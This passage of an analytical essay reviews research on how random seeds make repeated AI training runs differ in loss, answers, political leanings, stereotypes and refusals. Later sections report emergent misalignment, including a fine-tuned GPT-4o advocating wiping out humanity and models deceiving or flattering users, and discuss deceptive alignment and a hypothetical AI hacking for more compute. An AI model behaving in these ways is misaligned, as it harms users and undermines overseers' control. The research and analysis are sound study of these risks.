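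In another experiment described earlier, mollies raised without a predator became less alike in feeding time but more alike in activity. The model could explain both results if activity was approaching a target while feeding time was still developing. But unless researchers establish independently which traits have reached a target, they can make the model fit almost any change in variance after the fact.

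Fruit flies, by contrast, already have their turning preferences when they enter the maze, perhaps because chance affected the wiring of their brains as they formed and that wiring lasted. This still fits the general idea that chance differences arise and then persist, but not the versions of the model that depend on learning or skill.

Ehlman and colleagues propose a more direct test. Experimenters would give animals the same average chance of finding food and record what each animal finds and how it behaves over time. Individual differences should last longer where food is less predictable and shrink as the animals learn what to expect. The records would also show whether early luck predicts later behavior.

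## Training the same AI model more than once

In the simulations of developing animals, individuals differed only because a computer drew different random numbers for each. Training an AI model also depends on random numbers, and researchers can train the same model repeatedly and compare the results.

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. A training run is one complete training, from the starting weights to the final ones. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Developers first train it at length on general text, which is called pretraining, and then shape its behavior through post-training.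 Post-training often includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Researchers also fine-tune models for single tasks, and many experiments on repeated training do this because it takes far less computation than pretraining.

### Where the differences come from

A computer produces random numbers with a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. In a training run, the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In many runs, it also determines which parts of the network the software switches off at each step, a technique called dropout that is used to keep the network from memorizing its examples.

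Training runs with the same seed can still differ, because computers round the results of their calculations, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Chips for training AI perform many such additions in parallel, and the order in which the parts finish can change from run to run.

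In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained an image-recognition network 16 times on the same type of chip with every seed fixed. The finished networks classified between 77.3 and 80.2 percent of the test images correctly, but their accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1 to 90.5 percent. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 83.8 percent did not know or were unsure that runs with fixed seeds could differ.

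### Repeating a run exactly

Programmers can eliminate these differences too, under strict conditions. According to *Reproducibility* (2018), part of the documentation for the widely used software library PyTorch, they must fix every seed and avoid operations whose result depends on timing, which often slows training. Even then, identical results aren't guaranteed with a different version of the library or different hardware.

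In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas trained a language model with 163 million weights twice, more than a month apart and on different machines of the same type. The two files of final weights were identical down to the last bit. A programmer can replay a training run and change one thing. Biologists cannot do this with an animal's development, because even clone-mates in matched compartments differ in countless molecular events that nobody recorded.

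Thomas then changed the seeds, either all at once or separately for the starting weights and for the random choices during training. The table shows each model's loss on the same test text, where lower is better. Each row includes one run that also appears in another row.

| What varied | Loss in three runs | Difference between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the seed controls | 3.692, 3.673, 3.654 | 0.038 |
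| Starting weights only | 3.681, 3.674, 3.664 | 0.017 |
| Random choices during training only | 3.692, 3.681, 3.681 | 0.011 |

The differences are small, but some changes of seed lowered the loss more than one deliberate improvement to the training method, which lowered it by only 0.014. Thomas concluded that the starting weights matter more than later randomness. Three runs per row are too few to establish this, and larger studies have conflicting results. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024) reviews two studies that found the starting weights more important than the order of the data and one that found the opposite. A fourth study, by Summers and Dinneen, may explain the conflict. They found that changing a single bit in the starting weights made two runs disagree as much as changing all the random choices did. If any small difference is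 enough to produce the full effect, the effects of the separate sources of randomness do not add up to the total variance, and ranking the sources means little.

### Changing a single weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when training is sensitive to small changes. They copied a partly trained image network, altered one copy slightly, and trained both with identical data and random numbers. Any difference between the trained copies therefore came from the alteration.

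To compare the two finished networks, the researchers mixed the networks' weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 but the mixture halfway between them has a loss of 2.0, the networks are separated by a barrier of 1.9. A barrier indicates that training has reached two separate solutions, like two valleys with a ridge between them. If there is no barrier, the networks are probably variants of one solution.

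Kwok and colleagues found that altering a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same small alterations had much less effect only 0.5 percent of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large alterations, about a tenth the size of the original random weights, produced one. A wider, shallower network and a gentler start to training reduced the early sensitivity but did not eliminate it.

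Two networks with different weights can still do the same thing if they differ only in the order of their internal units. Kwok and colleagues tried to match up the units, but this did not lower the barriers. The networks also represented the same images differently, further evidence that they had learned different functions. In the simplest model of self-reinforcement, the differences would grow exponentially, but they did not.

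These experiments used image networks trained from scratch. Kwok and colleagues tested language models only in fine-tuning, where pretrained networks were generally much less sensitive. Yet longer pretraining did not always make language models more stable. For BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, the version with the longest pretraining had the largest barriers on two of the tasks. OLMo, a newer model with billions of weights, also became less stable in some cases when the researchers fine-tuned it on math problems. Starting from the same pretrained model therefore does not guarantee that later training will reach the same solution.

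### Equal scores and different rules

Separate solutions can differ greatly in how they answer unfamiliar questions, as McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer that produces the answer.

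All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on new examples of the kind they were trained on. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the questions, and the models were either all right or all wrong on 72 percent of them.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences designed to expose a shortcut, which is to assume that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. This often works, but it fails when the words change places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." On such pairs, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. Some models apparently used the shortcut every time, while others took some account of who did what to whom. Their scores on familiar questions barely reflected this difference. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings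 of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the models that used the shortcut and those that did better lay in separate valleys of the kind that Kwok and colleagues looked for.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call training underspecified if many different networks would do equally well on data like the training data. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because 3 and 7 solve it as well as 5 and 5. Training returns one of the many suitable networks, and an arbitrary detail such as the seed can determine which one.

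D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a more familiar failure, in which the training data are misleading. If surgeons have drawn ink marks around suspicious moles, for example, a network can learn to look for ink instead of cancer, and every run should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues instead found that runs with equal scores on ordinary tests failed differently on specially designed ones, in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

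The 100 models that McCoy and colleagues compared all came from one pretraining run, so comparing them could not show how chance affects pretraining. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provided 25 versions of BERT, each pretrained from a different seed. Later collections have included models that write text one token at a time, as chatbots do.

### The average and the single answer

Jordan trained an image network 60,000 times and showed how runs can disagree yet get such similar scores. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on a test of 10,000 images. But a run that did well on half of the images did no better than average on the other half, so most of its apparent advantage was luck with particular images. Jordan estimated that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the networks' accuracy would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 percentage points.

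Results on individual images were much less predictable. One image was classified correctly in 36.2 percent of runs and another in 60.7 percent. If the two outcomes were independent, a run would get both right about 22.0 percent of the time (0.362 × 0.607). The actual figure was 21.8 percent. Across thousands of such nearly independent outcomes, lucky and unlucky ones largely cancel out, so the average can be stable even if the runs disagree on particular images.

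*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of stability in language models. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The table shows four of these tasks, each with two possible answers. The last column, calculated from the average accuracy, shows how often two runs would agree if each made its mistakes on random questions.

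| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Same answer in two runs | Expected with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? | 92.0% | 0.07 points | 96% | 85% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.1% | 0.24 points | 95% | 75% |
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 68.4% | 2.8 points | 79% | 57% |
| Which of two causes or effects is more plausible? | 73.2% | 12.8 points | 68% | 61% |

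In the first task, accuracy barely changed between runs, but two runs gave different answers to about one question in 25. Most mistakes were shared, since the runs would have disagreed on about one question in seven if their mistakes had been random. In the last task, the average score itself was unstable between runs. Zhou and colleagues suspect that small training sets contribute to this instability, but the connection between training set size and instability was weak across all the tasks.

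Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the comparison to pretraining. They used Pythia, a family of language models trained on a public collection of about 300 billion tokens, mostly in English. They compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run had different starting weights and used the data in a different order.

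To compare answers to multiple-choice questions, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If a question has four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25 percent, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. Accuracy was much more consistent. In tests where the models did better than guessing, only two of the 50 runs fell more than two standard deviations from the average for models of their size.

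Both runs had 410 million weights, the largest size in the study. Their loss rose suddenly during training and their accuracy dropped. Their weight statistics had begun to look unusual long before then, but van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably. Most runs follow much the same course, but occasionally one goes wrong in a way that affects its average score as well as single answers.

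### When runs diverge and when they converge

Comparing chosen answers misses differences in how strongly models favor them. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore compared the probabilities that models assign to every possible next token. They used a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence of A from B = sum over tokens of A's probability × log (A's probability ÷ B's probability)

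Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the," and only "mat" and "floor" can follow. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and model B gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is

0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.4) = 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13 bits

It would be 0 if the probabilities were identical. Starting from B instead of A gives 0.15 bits, so the order matters, and Fehlauer and colleagues average over pairs of models. Both models in the example give "mat" the higher probability, so a test that recorded only their first choice would show no difference between them.

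The example also shows how two models can improve while becoming less alike. If both started by giving each word a probability of 0.5, their divergence was 0. If the text continues with "mat," both have since become better at predicting it, but A has improved more than B, so their divergence has risen.

Fehlauer and colleagues applied the measure to five of the ten Pythia runs at each size, using 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not seen in training. They found four phases:

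| Training steps | Divergence between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing: every token is still about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | How to use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest | How to use context better |

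The runs became most alike when they had learned only how common each token is, which is easy to learn and leaves the runs little to differ on. They diverged when they began to use context, even though all of them were predicting better. The first three phases took less than 2 percent of training.

In the last phase, larger models converged faster, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had begun. One reason to expect convergence is that two models that perfectly matched the true probabilities of the text would make the same predictions. The training data therefore tend to pull runs together, but only on similar text. If reversed sentences are rare in training, this pull would not have made the models that McCoy and colleagues tested agree about them.

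Training runs came to agree well on common tokens and on grammatical words such as "the," but diverged more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended further apart than they started. Rare tokens often carry the specific content of a sentence, so two models can produce equally fluent English and still differ in what they are likely to write about.

Fehlauer and colleagues saw broadly the same phases in a test of grammar, and the later two in the MultiBERTs, for which no early versions were available. The fourth phase began at about the time the models formed induction heads, components that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. These components may stabilize training, but the timing does not prove it. The way training speeds up at the start may also have influenced the early phases. One of the five runs at the largest size was among the two that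 van der Wal and colleagues identified as outliers, so the result may understate how much ordinary runs of that size agree.

### Similar internal organization

Networks that give different answers may still be organized in much the same way. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to extract information such as parts of speech and sentiment from the internal activity of the Pythia models. The classifiers could extract similar amounts of information from models trained with different seeds, and the information appeared at similar stages of training.

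In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at a tiny model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, components that let it draw on earlier parts of the text. For each token, given the text before it, they estimated how slight changes to each head would affect the prediction of that token compared with predictions in general. This gave 16 numbers per token, and a program placed tokens with similar numbers close together on a flat map.

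The map became orderly during training, and Wang and colleagues compare its layout to an animal's body plan. Beginnings of words gathered in one region and ends of words in another. Tokens that continued a repeated sequence separated from the rest as the induction heads formed. Spaces and line breaks formed a projection the researchers call a "spacing fin."

Wang and colleagues trained the model with four random seeds. Each time, the same kinds of tokens tended to occupy the same parts of the map, and the overall structure was "remarkably similar," though with some differences. Marbled crayfish likewise share a body plan but vary in its details, although the comparison is loose. The map distorts distances because it flattens 16 dimensions into two, and four runs of one small model cannot show how often a different layout might occur.

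### Does the pattern hold in larger models?

Researchers have found stable averages and variable details in image networks, in fine-tuned language models and in pretraining runs of models with up to 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues chose that limit because of computing costs. They also mention that Madaan and colleagues had earlier pretrained Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, ten times. Madaan's group analyzed 21 intermediate stages of training but did not release them, so others cannot use them to check whether the four phases recur at that size.

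Training a small model now takes so little compute that repeating the training can be an ordinary part of an experiment's design. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, trained three models from different seeds on each of 96 artificial languages, 288 runs in all, to compare how well models learn different grammars.

The results of Fehlauer and colleagues give some reason to expect larger models to agree more closely, at least about ordinary text. But convergence in pretraining does not ensure agreement after fine-tuning, and larger models can vary more at that stage. In the 2023 version of *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.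 Other researchers have proposed reducing this instability by fine-tuning for longer in smaller steps, so the training method may matter as much as the model's size.

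## Whether repeated runs acquire the same values

Researchers cannot observe a language model's values directly, so they record its choices in moral dilemmas, the attitudes it expresses in surveys, the requests it refuses and its behavior in situations unlike its training tasks. Here, a behavioral tendency counts as a value if it stays reasonably stable when the same model is tested again. Repeated runs could differ in these tendencies even if they make similar predictions on ordinary text, as larger models increasingly do late in pretraining.

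### One model's answers and differences between runs

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so one model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose two training runs produce models with identical tendencies, and each model recommends telling a friend a painful truth in 60 percent of its answers. If researchers ask each model once, the two will disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). As with fish, researchers need repeated measurements to separate the spread of one model's answers (within-individual variance) from the spread of different runs' averages (among-individual variance).

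Researchers can remove most of the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable token, but its answers may still depend on how the questions are presented. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models the same survey questions in five formats. The formats differed in their instructions, the order of the options, and whether numbers or letters marked them. On average, switching formats changed between 28 and 51 percent of a model's answers, depending on the model and the format.

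Question format also affects how models respond to moral dilemmas. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely chose an action based on sanctity when it had several options, but agreed with such an action comparatively often when asked about it by itself. Comparing runs therefore requires the same questions in the same format, and even then the results may not show how the runs would answer in another format.

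### Political opinions learned in post-training

Liu and colleagues also ran one of the more direct tests of whether repeated post-training produces the same values. They took 200 questions from American opinion surveys for which the most common answer among Democrats differed from the most common answer among Republicans. They reworded some of the questions to make training sets, in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They then trained three pretrained models on these sets and scored each result:

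agreement score = answers matching Democrats ÷ (answers matching Democrats + answers matching Republicans)

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with the two groups equally often.

Every model began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example answers. Some then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. Others went through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers and training favors those with higher rewards. Two other training paths combined all three methods in different orders.

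All five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the data when the models answered reworded versions of the training questions. For example, a model trained on 70 percent Democratic answers would typically score above 0.7. To see whether this depended on chance, Liu and colleagues repeated every path with three seeds, which changed the order of the examples, some starting weights and the random sampling of answers in GRPO. The exaggeration appeared with every seed. The table shows the typical standard deviation of the agreement score between seeds, combined across the 11 training sets.

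| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

The largest standard deviation, 0.076, is small compared with the effect of the data. In a related experiment with Llama, replacing an entirely Republican training set with an entirely Democratic one moved the score from 0.00 to 0.99. But the variation between runs is not negligible. With a standard deviation of 0.076, if the average score is 0.70 and the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of runs will fall below 0.62 or above 0.78.

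Two runs with similar scores can have different opinions. If each sides with Democrats on half of the questions, both score 0.5, but they could agree on every question or on none. Image networks with nearly equal accuracy also disagreed about particular images. The seed comparison covered only questions about party whose content was in the training data, so it doesn't measure how consistently the models extended what they had learned to new questions, which is closer to what people usually mean by values.

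The models may also have learned to prefer certain option numbers, which is simpler than learning opinions. Liu and colleagues infer this because, when they listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the training data on the agreement score usually reversed as well, so that more Democratic training data produced more Republican answers. Some of the consistency between seeds may therefore come from a tendency to choose high or low numbers.

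Models that express the same opinion can also differ in how easily that opinion changes. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that favored Democrats after two stages of training. Some had favored Democrats since the first stage, while others had first favored Republicans. The researchers then scaled down the weight changes from the last stage. Among questions where the models had agreed with Democrats, those that had favored Democrats throughout switched to the Republican answer on about 1 percent, and those that had first favored Republicans switched on 59 percent. These differences came from the training data, not from seeds, but they show that a thorough comparison of runs would have to test how easily their values change, as well as which values they express.

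### Stereotyped answers in a Korean model

Post-training can also change attitudes unintentionally. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) fine-tuned a model with 27 billion weights to write shorter, plainer answers in Korean, using 519 examples that were not designed to change its social attitudes. Han then gave the model 8,139 questions that describe people from different social groups but do not give enough information to answer. The correct response is that the answer is unknown, and a model that names someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype.

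Han trained the model with three seeds. The share of questions with a stereotyped answer rose in all three runs, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points, so the largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest.

Testing one finished model twice in the same session changed its score by only 0.013 points. The gap between seeds was 0.68 points, about 50 times as large, so the runs evidently did differ on these questions. But many of the questions share the same wording, and a different set might have given different results. Once Han allowed for this, only the largest increase was statistically distinguishable from zero.

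A model can give more stereotyped answers because it names someone more often or because a larger share of the people it names fit the stereotype, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the model became more prejudiced. In the run with the largest increase, naming someone more often accounted for 1.15 of the 1.24 points. The unintended change was therefore mainly that the model answered more often without enough information.

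Han compared these runs with others that used the same prompts but different example answers. The table shows how much each run changed the share of questions for which the model named someone.

| Example answers used in training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, rewritten in the new style | +1.34 points | +0.46 | +0.65 |
| Original long answers | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Original answers, cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 |
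| Short, but with doubts and questions kept | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 |

In the first two rows, the training data determined the direction of the change, and the seed affected only its size. In the last row, the seed affected the direction too. Similarly, individuals vary much more within some inbred fly lines than within others. Three runs per row give only a rough idea of the spread, but the contrast suggests that how much the seed matters depends on the training set.

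*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found comparable variation in cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. Across three fine-tuning runs on the same instructions with different seeds, some biases were consistent, while others nearly disappeared in one run and were much stronger in another. Scores averaged over the seeds still correlated strongly with those of the original fine-tuned model. Averaging apparently reveals a typical result of the training.

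### Refusals and the effect of pretraining

These experiments all repeated fine-tuning but kept the pretrained model the same. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 on average between models that shared a pretraining run, but at only 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data.

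Experiments that vary only the fine-tuning seed may therefore understate how much complete training runs differ. To save computation, the researchers who studied political opinions and Korean writing style also left the pretrained weights unchanged and trained a small set of added ones. In a separate test with one seed, Liu and colleagues found that training all the weights exaggerated the imbalance in the data more. It might also change how far runs with different seeds diverge.

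According to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, an OpenAI developer known as Roon says that a model's "personality" can shift with every training run even if the data stay the same, partly because reinforcement learning involves randomness. This is a developer's remark rather than a measurement, and the evidence from models' political opinions supports it only in part. Adding GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, after SFT roughly doubled the spread between seeds for Qwen and nearly tripled it for OLMo, but lowered it for Llama.

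### Misconduct that spreads beyond the training task

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause misconduct in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some answers advocated wiping out humanity. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of data.

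Chance could plausibly determine whether the misconduct spreads. A model trained on bad financial advice could fit its examples by learning to give bad advice about money or about everything. The training data do not determine which rule it learns, just as ordinary examples did not determine whether BERT would rely on a shortcut. If random details of training determine the rule, some runs should learn the task equally well and still behave properly elsewhere.

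Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several learning schedules, which control how strongly each training step changes the weights. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better conduct on other subjects, but found no strong examples.

The largest advantage Zhang and colleagues could find also shrank as they evaluated the models on larger samples. That would happen if much of the advantage was luck in scoring, because the largest of many noisy differences is usually exaggerated. They conclude that the runs may have reached the same solution, or different solutions that all lead to misconduct. They also cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that models learn general misconduct more easily than misconduct confined to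 one subject. If so, most runs would learn general misconduct whatever their seed.

However, the search is only indirect evidence about seeds because it varied the learning schedule and covered one model and one dataset. A search of this size could also have missed a rare well-behaved run.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives another reason to think that chance has a limited role. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how similar each test question was to the training data, using the original model's internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning. Questions closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A pattern that researchers can predict before training should largely recur if they train the model again.

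A correlation of −0.73 accounts for only about half of the variance, so the seed could explain some of the rest. But some of it must also come from scoring errors, because an AI model scored the answers and its scores correlated at only about 0.6 with human ones.

Seemingly superficial changes to training data can have large effects. Li and colleagues changed the format of several training sets without changing their content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code. This lowered the rate of misconduct by an average of 52.5 percent.

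Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that even the length of the training answers matters. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to restore good conduct, and further risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

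This sensitivity to data resembles plasticity more than developmental noise, because a new format or length changes the expected behavior of every run. Two runs on identical data cannot differ for this reason, although they may see the examples in a different order. A developer who retrains a model on slightly revised data risks mistaking the result for a repeat of the earlier run.

The most direct evidence would be misconduct rates from many training runs that differ only in their seed. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues covers eight models and 13 datasets, but they trained each model only once on each dataset. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could misbehave in different ways. One might deceive people more often, for example, while another tells them what they want to hear. Their results can't show how much of this difference would recur with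 a new seed.

Domingues and colleagues also trained comparison models on harmless answers to the same prompts. They gave each pair of models the same seed, which they say rules out training randomness as the cause of any difference between them. That claim is too strong, because once the examples differ, the two runs may diverge by chance even if they started with the same random numbers. The comparison models showed almost no misconduct, which is better evidence that the harmful data caused the misconduct in the other models. But it does not show how much the amount or type of misconduct would vary if the researchers repeated the harmful training.

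### Similar values in different companies' models

Models from different companies have similar moral profiles. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 1,079 dilemmas to models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. Each dilemma had six possible actions, one for each concern in a revised version of moral foundations theory. With all six options available, every model most often chose actions based on care and fairness and rarely chose those based on sanctity or loyalty. The researchers attribute the similarity to the models' origins in Western industrialized countries and to their training data.

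At first sight, this is strong evidence that seeds matter little. Models from different companies differ in their seeds as well as in their data and training methods. If these causes act independently, their contributions add up:

variance between companies' models = variance from data and methods + variance from seeds

A small total difference between companies' finished models would imply a small contribution from seeds only if each company released the first model it trained. Developers test their models and try to correct unwanted behavior before release. The Decoder reports that OpenAI tries to limit shifts in its models' personalities. Liu and colleagues found that further supervised fine-tuning on balanced data removed a political preference regardless of its strength. Finished models may therefore be similar because companies have similar goals, even if the runs differed considerably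 before correction.

The models may also have acquired values from one another. Liu and colleagues had Llama models with opposite leanings answer questions about general knowledge, mathematics and the meaning of sentences, then trained smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on the answers. In every combination, the smaller model took on the leaning of the model that supplied the answers, although the training questions did not ask for opinions. If companies train on text written by other companies' models, their models could come to share values in the same way. That resemblance would be a poor guide to the effect of seeds, just as the resemblance between sister mollies was a poor guide to the effect of chance on a single embryo.

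The dilemmas may have made the models look more alike. GPT-4o wrote them, and Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to make all six actions equally attractive. Care was well represented in 1,068 of the dilemmas but sanctity in only 803. If the caring option is more convincing, models with different values will still choose it. A profile based on more than a thousand dilemmas can also hide disagreements about particular ones. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

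Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that models' preferences converge as the models grow larger. If they are right, repeated runs of a large model may agree more closely than runs of the small models used in most seed experiments. But larger models may also share more training data and undergo more correction, so comparing different models cannot show whether chance matters less in larger ones. To find out, researchers would have to train one large model several times from different seeds and compare the runs' values before anyone corrected them.

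## What biological noise implies for AI values

Until researchers compare the values of several complete training runs of one large model, the evidence from animals can only suggest what they might find. It can be used to support two opposite predictions. The argument from individuality predicts that runs will differ:

1. Animals with practically the same genes develop lasting differences in behavior even in closely matched surroundings.
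2. Chance events during development cause at least some of these differences.
3. Chance also affects ordinary training runs.
4. A model's values are lasting behavioral tendencies.
5. Therefore, runs of the same training recipe should produce models with different values.

The argument from the body plan predicts that runs will agree on what matters:

1. Developmental noise varies an animal's details but spares what is typical of its species. Every marbled crayfish is marbled, though each has its own pattern.
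2. Training runs of one recipe likewise share their general abilities and vary in details.
3. A model's core values are typical of its recipe.
4. Therefore, every run should acquire the same core values.

Both conclusions could be true of the same models. For example, every run might refuse to help with a murder, while only some recommend telling a friend a painful truth.

Individuality among genetically identical animals is a reason to expect some difference between models trained the same way, but it cannot be used to estimate how much, because repeatabilities measured in animals do not carry over to training runs. The analogy is also less necessary than it once was, since experiments with different seeds have already shown that chance affects some of the attitudes models express.

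The argument from the body plan is weakest at its third premise, which assumes most of what the argument is supposed to prove. Body plans form reliably partly because natural selection has spent a very long time removing embryos that failed to form one, and training recipes have no such history. Even if core values do repeat, they may be bad, like the misconduct that Zhang and colleagues could not avoid by varying the learning schedule.

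The strength of either argument therefore depends on whether the values that matter resemble the marbling or the individual pattern, and on whether training shrinks or enlarges early differences.

### Which values have to repeat

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that safety depends mainly on a model's motivation to reject opportunities for rogue behavior. In his view, the model need not want the same long-term future as people or have especially human-like motivations. If Carlsmith is right, models from different training runs could differ in many of their attitudes without becoming dangerous, provided that they all have this motivation.

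An experiment on a different kind of behavior suggests that some tendencies repeat across training runs while others vary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion weights to write out its reasoning in Greek. The original model never did so in 1,000 attempts, even when the question was in Greek. They trained one version three times, changing only the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek, but they left out the requested final line in 10, 41 and 3 percent of their answers.

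The language of reasoning is like the crayfish's marbling, and the training examples displayed it consistently. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that it was also so close to 100 percent Greek that it had little room to vary. The format failures show that a tendency with practical consequences can still depend on the seed, and so does a result from their logic questions, in which a model had to judge statements true, false or unknown. Changing the seed cut the share of true statements that one version recognized from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because it called them "unknown" instead.

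Ambiguous training data allow tendencies to vary between runs, but the network and the training method may favor one solution so strongly that every run finds it. In a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes networks that learn to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Either color or shape would work as a rule, but when the colors are swapped, Hubinger says, the networks always turn out to have learned the rule about color. By contrast, the BERT models that learned equally well from ordinary sentences differed in whether they relied on a shortcut.

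A model's tendency to reject rogue behavior is probably repeatable across training runs in some situations and uncertain in others. Developers can train on many examples of familiar misconduct, which should make refusing it fairly repeatable, but they cannot include every opportunity a more capable model will have. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) imagine AI systems that learn to automate a factory and later become able to hack computers for more computing power. What the systems learned from simpler tasks might not determine what they do then. Runs that agree on every familiar case could differ in such a situation, or they could all make the same choice, as the networks did with color.

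### Does training damp or amplify early differences?

Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, what a network learns early shapes what it learns later, so small differences in training can produce models that behave differently in unfamiliar situations. If it is low, later learning replaces the early solutions, and different training runs produce similar models. They ask whether a model's goals or its tendency to deceive would vary with the random seed, and remain "mostly agnostic" about which case describes real training.

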